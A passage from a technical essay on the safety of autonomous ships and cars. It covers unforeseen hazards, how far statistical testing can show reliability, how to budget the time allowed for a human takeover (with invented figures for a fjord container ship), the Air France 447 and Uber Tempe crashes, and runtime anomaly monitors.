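Some of their other proposals would help even then. They want passers-by to be able to warn a vehicle of danger, and the vehicle to carry contact details, if only on a printed sticker. In the fjord, the workboat crews know exactly where the net is, and they can tell the operator if the ship relays calls on the ordinary marine radio channel to the control centre. The designers only have to anticipate that somebody nearby may know something the ship does not.

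Marron and colleagues compiled their list from discussions with scientists and professionals and added to it after a workshop for students. They offer it as a starting point and report no trials, so it is unknown how much these rules would improve the way a vehicle handles its first encounter with something new.

### Shrinking the unknown region

ISO 21448 is an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, usually shortened to SOTIF. It covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, for example because a sensor cannot detect a certain object or a planning program handles a situation badly. The net is a hazard of this kind. As *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains, the standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous:

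| | Known to the designers | Unknown to the designers |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | The ship passes a moored ferry | A seaplane lands well astern and the ship's normal course keeps clear of it |
| **Hazardous** | Kayaks cross ahead of the ship | A net hangs between two workboats |

The aim is to make the class of unknown hazardous scenarios as small as possible. Engineers search for such scenarios, then redesign the vehicle or restrict its operation so that the ones they find are no longer hazardous. One search method, described in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), is to vary the parameters of a scenario systematically or at random. For the ship, a simulator could vary the speed, spacing and heading of two workboats over thousands of runs. It would find awkward combinations of boats, but no run would include a net unless someone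 had added nets to the simulator.

Records from real operation can reveal conditions that nobody specified. Some of these are triggering conditions, circumstances that expose a weakness in the system, such as low sun shining into a camera. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) treats more anomalous scenes than chance would explain as a sign that the engineers' model is missing a triggering condition, and adds a new one to the model. This method could turn an unexplained cluster of errors into a known hazard, but it needs enough errors to form a cluster, so it would not detect a hazard encountered only once in ten years, such as a net.

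Marron and colleagues suggest an easier exercise, in which designers imagine the vehicle in a more demanding setting and then apply what they learn to its real surroundings. A team that imagined the container ship in a crowded fishing harbour would probably think of nets within minutes, and might then ask whether any could turn up in the fjord.

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that finding enough triggering events may cost too much if their distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that very many rare kinds together account for much of the risk. Suppose a vehicle faces a thousand unknown hazards, each occurring once in a million hours. Together they occur about once every thousand hours. Engineers who find and fix ten of them remove only 1% of the danger.

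The standard nevertheless requires developers to show, with sufficient confidence, that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, it suggests 16 methods of evaluating that risk but no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios there are or how likely they are.

### Learning from the people who meet the ships

Asplund and Ulfvengren propose changing how engineering firms learn. They want firms to support "gatekeepers", employees who bring in outside information and make it understandable, and "organisational liaisons", who do the same between groups of engineers. They also recommend DevOps, which connects development closely with operation so that reports from the field quickly lead to changes. These reports should come from many people who encounter the ships and cover odd events as well as near accidents. In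 the fjord, a fish farmer might mention that rings break loose most winters, and a gatekeeper would see why the collision-avoidance team needed to know.

The proposal is sensible, but Asplund and Ulfvengren studied operators, not engineering firms, so they have no measurements of how many surprises better gatekeepers would prevent. The proposal would also mainly help on later voyages, because the operator who is nine minutes from the net has to manage with what the firm has already learned.

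They also identify an accountability problem. Engineers' support matters most when much of the ship's technology has failed, which is also when the firm is most exposed to blame for giving the operator wrong information. The firm may therefore be tempted to shut down its information services and leave the operator with only rudimentary support.

### What failure-free operation can show

If engineers cannot list the unknown hazards, they might hope to show by testing that such hazards rarely cause harm. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability that a fleet operates for n hours without one is e^(−λn). Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate after n failure-free hours, λ = −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been below 5%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen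 probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand for zero-event rules of this kind.

Showing with 95% confidence that a fleet's failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340 years for a thousand vehicles running day and night. A single failure in that time would raise the upper bound on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the total number of hours run.

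The calculation assumes that the vehicle, its software and its surroundings stay the same, and that somebody notices every failure. Safe crossings in summer are little evidence of how the vehicle would cope with the winter storms that break fish farms apart. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), testing supports a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested. Each update that addresses a newly discovered hazard therefore weakens the statistical evidence, even if it makes the vehicle safer.

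Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) is the classic statement of the problem. Its target is one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure would still give a very imprecise estimate.

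They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how fast a program improves as programmers remove its faults. In older experimental data, one program's probability of failure fell from 0.98 per input after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

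The other shortcut is redundancy. If three programs vote on each output, each fails once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program each processed a million inputs. Versions failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

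Multiplying miss rates also greatly overstates the protection a human operator adds, because the operator sees the fjord through the ship's cameras and radar. When those sensors don't detect a hazard, the software and the operator are both likely to miss it. If the software misses one hazard in a thousand and the operator misses one in a hundred, both will therefore miss more than the one in 100,000 that multiplication gives.

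*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) makes the corresponding calculation for cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars were at least as safe, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. To show that they were 20% safer, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it existed, the same fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

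Testing for less severe events takes far less driving. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, replied that crashes might be the better measure, since seat belts and airbags will continue to stop many crashes from becoming fatal. About a million miles would then be enough, or 10,000 miles each for 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock's figure for reported crashes is 1.6 million. Measuring crashes makes testing practical, but it assumes that crashes caused by automation are about as deadly as those caused by people. A new kind of failure could well be deadlier, for instance if a car did not detect an obstacle and hit it without braking.

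Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that Kalra and Paddock ignore what engineers know about a car before it reaches the road. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a limited prior belief and makes the most pessimistic assumption consistent with it. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the remaining 10% is the probability that the car is only just worse than human drivers. The odds that it is the hundred-times-safer car then start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence.

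Each mile without a death slightly raises the odds of the safer possibility. After n such miles, the odds have grown by a factor of about e^((p−ε)n), where p is the human death rate per mile and ε is the engineers' target. Raising the odds from 9:1 to 19:1 requires a factor of 19/9, which takes 69 million miles. If the engineers begin with only 10% confidence, the odds start at 1:9, so the factor needed is 171 and the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

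This method takes proper account of sound engineering, but someone still has to supply the starting confidence. Unknown unknowns affect that judgement too, since an engineer may be too confident precisely because they have not thought of nets. Updates also still require a lot of driving. After 69 million safe miles with one version, 99% prior confidence that a new version is no worse leaves another 19 million miles to drive, and 80% confidence leaves 170 million.

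Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that only "relatively modest" levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is a little more hopeful, finding that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case but that this is unlikely to be practical in all. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* is a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Its author, who also worked on a follow-up to Kalra and Paddock's study, writes that people still claim great levels of safety on seriously inadequate evidence.

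Researchers have recently tried to get more information from less driving. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reviews methods that generate rare, dangerous scenarios much more often than they occur in traffic. In one such method, importance sampling, engineers correct for the higher frequency by giving each result a smaller weight. This can save a lot of simulated driving, but weighting can't account for scenarios the simulator doesn't include. Another approach is staged deployment, in which a developer starts with limited exposure and expands it as safe operation accumulates. The unknown hazards remain, but fewer vehicles are exposed to them while the evidence is weak.

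### Estimating the chance of something new

Analysts can also use operators' records to estimate how often something new will turn up. Suppose a fleet of container ships has recorded 400 interventions by remote operators. Analysts sort them into kinds, such as "kayaks near the bow" or "position signal lost", and find that 30 interventions were each the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next intervention will be of a new kind is 30/400, or 7.5%.

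To see why this works, imagine that each of the 400 interventions in turn had come last. It would then have been new only if no other intervention was of the same kind, which is true of 30 of them. Let pᵢ be the probability that an intervention is of kind i, and f₁ the number of kinds seen exactly once in n interventions. The expected value of f₁/n is Σ pᵢ(1−pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The expected chance that the next intervention is of a new kind is Σ pᵢ(1−pᵢ)ⁿ, which is slightly smaller.

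Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the estimate to software testing and call it a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in 53% of samples. The 7.5% is therefore better read as a central estimate that may be too high or too low.

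The method needs no list of unknown hazards, but the interventions should be independent draws from the same mix of situations, with the same ships, software, routes and seasons. The record must also include every intervention. If operators report the first kayak but not later ones, kayaks will look rare and the estimate will be too high.

The estimate also depends on how finely the analysts divide the kinds. If they split "small boat without AIS" by weather, light and type of boat, more interventions become unique. If every intervention counts as its own kind, the estimate is 100%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the same effect in data from wearable motion sensors. Dividing 14 types of activity by sensor tilt and movement intensity produced 78 observed states, and a larger share of the data fell into states with few examples. With a still finer division, about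 95% of the data fell into states with fewer than five examples. Analysts should therefore fix the categories before they count, and base them on what the operator would have to do differently.

Forecasts further ahead are less reliable. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that a standard estimator of how many new kinds will appear works well until the sample has doubled but can become unstable beyond that. The fleet's record could support a forecast for the next 400 interventions, but probably not the next 4,000.

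A more serious limitation is that the record contains only situations in which somebody intervened. If the fjord ship classifies both workboats with confidence and the operator doesn't look at the picture, the encounter won't be recorded, even if it ends in an accident. The 7.5% is the chance that the next intervention is of a new kind. It doesn't measure how often ships meet new hazards without intervention. Zhao and colleagues similarly warn against basing safety claims on the trend in disengagements, which occur when a test driver takes over from an autonomous car.

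Analysts must also interpret the interventions carefully. Salako and Muhammad show that records that count failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to use them cautiously. They also note that a safe outcome after a vehicle brakes does not prove that it needed to brake. Likewise, if an operator turns the ship away from the workboats, analysts have to reconstruct what the ship would have done without the intervention.

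Neither 3/n nor the Good–Turing estimate measures severity. Two fleets that have each run for a million hours without an accident have the same bound on their accident rate, even if one carries containers and the other carries 300 passengers per ship. A new kind of intervention might involve a harmless patch of seaweed or a net that disables the ship. Pal and colleagues propose a version of their measure that weights each state by its consequences, but someone would have to assign weights to situations that nobody has seen.

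### What designers can settle without knowing the cause

Designers can still settle four parts of a takeover in advance. They can specify who has authority over the ship, including when the operator and the software disagree. They can make the override work the same way whatever the reason for using it. They can require the ship to limit its speed and keep clear of obstacles, so that the operator has extra time. And they can specify what the ship does if nobody answers.

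None of these rules requires a list of hazards, but each can fail. A time reserve calculated from what the sensors detect may be too short for something they miss. A default action can be wrong for a particular event. Marron and colleagues show motorists in Japan in 2011 turning round and driving away from an approaching tsunami. A car programmed to stop for anything it could not interpret would have stayed in the wave's path.

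Designers cannot specify the right action for an event they have not imagined, or say which piece of information will reveal it. In the fjord, that information is a row of floats in a camera picture or a radio call from a workboat. Designers can give the operator the picture and the radio, but they cannot write an alert for floats whose importance they don't know.

Feary and Roth describe a much more extreme case at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, where an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power for monitoring and controlling the cooling systems. The prepared procedures no longer applied, so the operators improvised, for example by using car batteries to power sensors and check the plant's state. Nobody could reasonably expect a designer to have written that procedure, but a designer can provide terminals for an outside power supply without knowing what will cut off the normal one.

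## Setting the time allowed for a takeover

An operator with a camera view, a radio and a working override still needs time to use them. Designers have to set that time in advance by comparing how long the automation can keep the vehicle safe with how long a person needs to take over.

### The condition a takeover has to meet

Rødseth and colleagues define the response deadline, T_DL, and the maximum response time, T_MR, for a particular operational scenario. T_MR runs until the operator has reached the controls, gained situational awareness and is ready to act. Suppose the ship requests a takeover at time t. The automation can cope until at least t + T_DL, and the operator will be ready by t + T_MR at the latest. To avoid a gap in which nobody can control the ship, the operator has to be ready first:

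t + T_MR < t + T_DL, or simply T_DL > T_MR.

The condition compares the shortest time the automation might last with the longest time a person might need to take over. Using an average for either time would defeat the condition's purpose of covering the worst case.

A ship has several functions, each with its own deadline, and the ship's T_DL is the shortest of these deadlines. If the navigation software can carry on for ten minutes but a battery fault needs a decision within two, the operator has two minutes.

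T_MR depends largely on where the operator is and what they are doing. Rødseth and colleagues suggest about 20 minutes for a sleeping crew who have to get to the controls, about one minute for someone awake but busy with another task, and almost nothing for someone already at the controls. An owner might therefore leave the bridge empty on a calm night at sea but have someone at the controls in port.

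Designers can rely on the condition only if the automation can work out its own deadline. Constrained automation can do this, so it can alert the operator early enough. Partial automation can also manage alone for a while, but it cannot calculate for how long. A simple autopilot, for example, holds a heading but cannot predict when that heading will become dangerous. Operators using partial automation therefore have to judge for themselves how long they can safely leave the controls.

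### A worked budget for the fjord ship

All the figures in this example are invented. The container ship is travelling at 10 knots, or about 5.1 metres per second, towards a small boat that has lost power. The ship's sensors first detect the boat at 1,000 metres, and the ship needs 300 metres to avoid it. The automation can therefore wait for an operator while the ship covers the other 700 metres. If R is the detection range, D the distance needed to avoid the obstacle and v the speed at which the two are closing, then

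T_DL = (R − D) / v = (1,000 − 300) / 5.14 ≈ 136 seconds.

The alert takes 2 seconds to reach the operator, who needs 15 seconds to turn to this ship, 60 to understand the situation, and 20 to decide what to do and give the order. T_MR is therefore 97 seconds, which leaves 39 seconds to spare.

In fog, the sensors do not detect the boat until it is 700 metres away. T_DL falls to about 78 seconds, and the operator is 19 seconds too late. Rearranging the formula gives the shortest acceptable detection range, D + v × T_MR, which is about 800 metres here. Designers can use this calculation to set the visibility limit in an operational design domain (ODD). A limit chosen for one speed and staffing arrangement may be wrong for another.

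| Situation | T_DL | T_MR | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, 10 knots | 136 s | 97 s | 39 s |
| Fog, 10 knots | 78 s | 97 s | −19 s |
| Fog, 6 knots | 130 s | 97 s | 33 s |
| Fog, 10 knots, operator already at this ship's station but not following events | 78 s | 82 s | −4 s |
| Fog, 10 knots, operator already following this ship | 78 s | 52 s | 26 s |

Slowing down is the simplest remedy, and any speed below about 8 knots would meet the condition. The table uses an avoidance distance of 300 metres at every speed, although a slower ship can usually stop in a shorter distance.

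Keeping the operator at the station saves the 15 seconds needed to turn to the ship, which is not quite enough. The operator must also have been following events, which in this example halves the time needed to understand them. An operator following events on one ship in fog has less attention for the other two.

The ship could also enter its fallback state sooner. If it begins to stop as soon as it detects the boat, and then holds position, the operator has as long to take over as the wind and battery allow. But a ship that stops for every doubtful radar echo will make slow progress, and in a narrow channel it may become an obstacle itself.

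Designers also need to specify when each period ends. Rødseth and colleagues end T_MR when the operator is ready to act, so the distance the ship covers while responding to the order must be included in D. If one team assumes the operator's 20 seconds include the ship's response and another assumes they don't, the budget can be too short.

### When the automation gets its own deadline wrong

T_DL is a prediction, and an unforeseen event can make any term in it wrong. A shipping container floating almost level with the surface might go undetected until it is 400 metres away, which would make T_DL 19 seconds. A rope around a propeller might double the distance the ship needs to turn, cutting T_DL to 78 seconds in clear weather. If the drifting boat restarted its engine and came towards the ship at 10 knots, the closing speed would double and T_DL would be 68 seconds.

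Designers can allow for such errors by requiring more time than calculated, for instance by making T_DL at least twice T_MR. The size of this reserve is partly guesswork, because nobody knows how large the next error will be.

A reserve would not help with the drifting fish pen, because the software treats the gap between the workboats as open water and so calculates no deadline. The ship would reach the net in nine minutes and has to turn 300 metres before it, so the real deadline is about eight minutes, far longer than the operator's 97 seconds.

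In effect, the automation has changed from constrained to partial without anyone knowing. An operator who has relied on the software to alert them in time now needs to judge for themselves how closely to watch, but has no reason to start doing so.

Operator-initiated takeovers are also difficult to time. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that many driver interventions have no request to measure from, so it works backwards from when the log shows the automation disengaged to the driver's first action. This shows the order of drivers' actions, but not how long the danger had been visible before they noticed it.

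### How long people take

The figures for ships range from seconds to minutes, mainly because studies assume different starting situations. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, treated an ordinary merchant ship as autonomous from its captain's point of view, since a junior officer runs it until something makes them call the captain to the bridge. They asked 47 master mariners how long they needed to get there and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. The average was 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call, but the longest answers were 10 and 30 minutes respectively. More experienced captains did not report shorter times.

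When they recalled their most stressful call, the captains said they had needed 3.1 minutes on average and had 8.1 available. That left an average margin of five minutes, though a captain who needed ten would have been too late. The figures rely on memory and include the walk to the bridge, which an operator ashore would not have to make. However, captains are briefed by a colleague, while a remote operator may have only the alarms. Respondents rated the officer's handover as effective in 27 of 37 stressful cases, compared with 18 for the bridge alarms.

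Shyshova and colleagues (2024) ran experiments on takeovers of highly automated inland vessels. Their first results suggest that a takeover can take more than 20 seconds even in a simplified scenario, according to *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025). Christensen and colleagues use this to argue that a ship should make a cautious manoeuvre while it waits for the operator to take over.

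Even a minute may be barely enough time for an operator to take over. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) asked 32 gamers and navigators to watch one or three simulated vessels for 5 or 30 minutes. Each participant then faced two critical events, one that the automation detected and one that they had to notice themselves. They had 20 or 60 seconds to respond, with or without a decision support system. Performance was worse with 20 seconds, with three vessels, and without the support system, but neither gamers nor navigators did better overall. Because the experiment fixed the time available, its results show which conditions make a takeover harder but don't give a value for T_MR. The event that the automation detected always came first, so practice may have affected how participants handled the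 second.

Researchers have much more data on car drivers. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. Almost all the studies used simulators. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) cites records of 1,143 takeovers from four car manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

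The range is wide partly because people take longer to respond when they have more time. The slowest average in the meta-analysis came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In studies that compared a long time budget with a short one, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer with the long one. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they want to. Drivers who have time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat before taking over. A slow response in a test with ample time therefore doesn't establish how long the same person would need in an emergency.

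Drivers who had been holding a device also took 1.33 seconds longer to take over, and those taking over for the first time took about a second longer than on their second attempt. Most of the studies tested people repeatedly, so their averages probably understate the time drivers need on a first attempt, and an operator who meets an unforeseen event is always handling it for the first time.

Reviews conflict on some of the other effects. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates urgent requests with longer takeover times and heavy traffic with shorter ones. The review by Zhang and colleagues found the opposite in both cases. In both reviews, longer time budgets are associated with longer takeover times. Because the direction of such basic effects is disputed, designers would be unwise to take an average from the literature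 and adjust it for their own vehicle.

There is less evidence on remote drivers, and it is more recent. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024) reports that reading beforehand slowed remote drivers' reactions by an average of 5.3 seconds. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 74 metres in that time. Reisinger (2025), in *Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop*, tested 47 people in a simulator and found that extra warning time was especially helpful in complex traffic, and that adding sensor data to the video also helped. These results suggest that a control centre should not use one T_MR for every call, because the same operator will need longer at a busy junction than on an empty street.

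Sometimes the operator does not respond at all. Bogg and Birrell (*Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, 2026) had 24 people monitor three to nine simulated vehicles. When a vehicle asked for help, participants intervened 92% of the time. They only had to pass the vehicle to another operator, so in real use the second operator's response time would have to be added to theirs.

### Why the average is the wrong figure

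Suppose the fjord operator's total response time has a median of 60 seconds and follows a log-normal distribution, in which most times are fairly near the middle but a few are very long. If the standard deviation is 0.5 on the natural logarithmic scale, the average is 68 seconds. That is half of the 136 seconds available in clear weather, yet the operator would be late in about one takeover in twenty. One response in a hundred would take more than 192 seconds, and one in a thousand more than 281.

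On these assumptions, about one response in six would take longer than the 97 seconds that the worked budget treats as a maximum, so adding up a reasonable time for each step does not give a true maximum. Adding up the worst time for each step would be safer, but the total might be too long for the ship to be useful, and an operator will rarely be at their slowest in every step. Designers also can't assume that quick steps will make up for slow ones, because a tired operator may be slow throughout.

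Zhang and colleagues also argue that crash risk depends on unusually slow responses rather than the mean response time. Accidents may come from responses slower than even the 99.999th percentile, such as when a driver has fallen asleep. They also note that studies left out drivers who did not react at all, which makes the reported averages too low. For these reasons, they say their data cannot support a general recommendation for a safe time budget.

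Eriksson and Stanton (2017), cited in the 2026 study of driver takeovers, found that drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no emergency. They argued that researchers should publish the full distribution of takeover times, including the long tail of slow responses. A designer who has only the average cannot tell how long the slowest drivers took.

Measuring how often takeovers are late requires a lot of data. If 32 people each took over once and all were in time, the true proportion of late takeovers could still be as high as 9% at the 95% confidence level. To lower that bound to 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 takeovers with none late, under conditions like those in real operation.

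Since nobody can measure a true maximum, designers must choose a cut-off and plan for operators who take longer. If they set T_MR for the example ship at the 99th percentile, 192 seconds, the ship must detect obstacles about 1,290 metres away at 10 knots. About one operator in a hundred will not be ready in that time, and the ship must then enter its fallback state without them. Some road rules similarly fix how long a car must wait for its driver before it acts alone.

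### Taking the controls and understanding the situation

Many of the short takeover times in driving research measure when a driver first brakes, steers or presses a button, but situational awareness takes longer to return. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a report on drivers of automated cars, divides situational awareness into perceiving what is around the vehicle, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In the fjord, an operator may immediately see two workboats, take a while to realise that they are holding a net, and only then work out that the ship will hit it.

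UDV's *Takeover times in highly automated driving (level3)* reports a simulator study of 60 drivers aged 20 to 76. After a very distracting drive, 90% looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals within 6 to 7, and switched off the automation within 7 to 8. By then they were in control of the car but did not necessarily understand the traffic.

Lu, Happee and de Winter cite research showing that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situational awareness. In a simulator experiment by Samuel and colleagues (2016), drivers needed at least 8 seconds' warning to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as people who had been driving all along. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that stabilising the steering can take longer still, up to about 40 seconds.

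The speed of the early and late parts of a takeover may also depend on different factors. In the simulator study in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with better situational awareness looked up and pressed the mode switch sooner, but their takeover time depended more on their spare mental capacity. A better alarm may therefore shorten the first reaction without much reducing the time the driver needs to think.

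The review of 51 studies found that shorter takeover times went with harder braking and steering, and with moderately more crashes. Hurrying may not have caused the crashes, because people respond fastest in the most dangerous situations, but a short takeover time is still poor evidence of a safe takeover. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the quality of the manoeuvre as well as the first input.

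For the fjord ship, this affects what counts as the end of T_MR. If the console stops timing when the operator presses "take control", it might record a response of 17 seconds and leave out the 60 seconds the operator still needs to understand the situation. The automation also should not stop avoiding obstacles as soon as the operator presses the button.

### Why people are slow to return

Researchers call a person who no longer takes an active part in controlling a machine "out of the loop". Such a person finds it hard to take back control partly because they have become less vigilant, and long periods with little to do can also make them sleepy. The evidence on how much this slows a takeover is mixed. In the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, monitoring for 30 minutes instead of 5 affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. However, a real watch can last for hours, and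 participants in an experiment know that something is likely to happen.

People out of the loop also lose situational awareness. Someone steering a ship has to keep track of nearby traffic, and notices how the ship responds to the wind and the rudder. A person who only monitors the ship can miss these things without any immediate consequence. When the alert comes, they have to work out what has happened, what the automation has been doing about it, and why they need to intervene. An operator ashore has fewer clues because they cannot feel the ship slow down or hear an engine change pitch.

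Skills also decay without practice. Bainbridge points out that an experienced operator may become inexperienced after a long time spent monitoring. This matters most during a takeover, because something has usually gone wrong and the operator needs more skill than usual. In the worked budget, a lack of practice would mainly lengthen the final 20 seconds, but it could also lead to a clumsy manoeuvre that needs more than 300 metres.

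A sudden alarm can startle the operator, an involuntary reaction that can briefly disrupt thinking and movement. The effect is worse if the operator also cannot make sense of the situation. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who could anticipate a takeover request responded about half a second sooner. Operators cannot have this advantage when the designers did not foresee the event and the software did not predict it.

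Better automation can make these problems worse, one of Bainbridge's ironies. An operator whose ship needs help once a year gets less practice than one whose ship needs it every week, and has more reason to expect an uneventful day. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

This is a problem for the condition T_DL > T_MR, because an unforeseen event can make the real deadline shorter than calculated and is also likely to slow the operator. Designers who test the two times separately, in familiar situations, may therefore overestimate the time to spare for both reasons.

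### Air France 447: fast control, slow understanding

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. According to the final report by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, the captain left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. About eight minutes later, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes, and the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05.

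One of the co-pilots announced almost immediately that he had the controls. This was an excellent takeover time by the measure most driving studies use. But he made mainly nose-up inputs, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. The stall warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. The captain returned after about a minute and a half, and the recording ended 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

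The automation gave the crew no time to prepare, because it handed over control as soon as it detected unreliable airspeed data. But the aircraft was still flying normally. The crew could have kept it close to level flight with suitable pitch and thrust settings, and valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute, so they had some time to work out what was wrong as long as they did not destabilise the aircraft first.

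The BEA concluded that startle played a major part in the crew's handling of the aircraft and in their failure to understand the situation. Neither co-pilot had trained at high altitude in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and nobody in the cockpit mentioned the stall warning. Blocked probes were a known hazard, and the aircraft's certification had relied on crews to recognise the problem and respond correctly. A time allowance based on how quickly a pilot could take the controls would not have accounted for the crew's failure to understand what was happening.

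### The Tempe crash: an alert with 0.2 seconds left

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with one operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that the car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software changed its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and with each change it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

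The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had added a one-second delay to prevent the car from reacting to false alarms, so the audible alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, as the car began to slow. The operator had been looking down towards a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. She took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked after it.

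No one could have used that alert, because even the fastest average takeover time in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues was 0.69 seconds. An alert at the first detection would have left 5.6 seconds. That is enough for an average driver to touch the controls, but less than the 7 to 8 seconds it took for 90% of the distracted drivers in UDV's study to switch off the automation. The software had not yet predicted a collision at first detection, so it could not have issued a useful alert then.

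Uber therefore relied on the operator to initiate a takeover, which required watching the road closely enough to keep T_MR near zero. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its operators and for doing too little to counter the complacency that automation encourages. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

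## Detecting trouble and keeping safe until a human has control

A time budget starts only when something triggers the takeover request. The alert in Tempe came too late to use, and in the fjord there may be no alert at all. Designers therefore need a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the system is still within its limits, and a fallback that keeps the vehicle safe while the operator gets ready.

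### What can trigger a takeover request

The simplest monitor compares a measurement with a limit, such as a wind speed of 12 metres per second. This can catch an event that nobody foresaw, as long as the event changes something the ship measures. For example, if a rope wraps around a propeller, the motor draws more current and the ship falls behind its commanded speed, so a limit on either the current or the speed shortfall would raise an alert. But the drifting net changes no measurement until the ship runs into it.

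*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what designers should record for each condition they monitor: the assumption behind it, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who must confirm or resolve the event. It also recommends watching for gradual decline. A ship that replans its route six times in ten minutes may be in trouble even though it has crossed no limit.

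Self-diagnosis tests whether each of the machine's components responds, whether two sensors agree, and whether the ship's movement matches its commands. Because it checks for the effects of a fault, it can detect a disabled radar whether the cause was salt, lightning or a bird. It misses hazards like the net, where every sensor works as designed. It may also find a fault without revealing the consequences, as with the failed altimeter in the crash near Amsterdam.

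An out-of-distribution detector measures how much the current situation differs from those the system has met before, so it needs no list of hazards. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, turn a description of each scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They store the embeddings of ordinary scenes and compare each new one with them. In the simplest version, the anomaly score of a new embedding e is

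s(e) = −max cos(e, eᵢ),

where the eᵢ are the stored embeddings and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. They set the alarm threshold so that 95% of ordinary scenes fall below it, which means that about one ordinary scene in twenty will raise an alarm.

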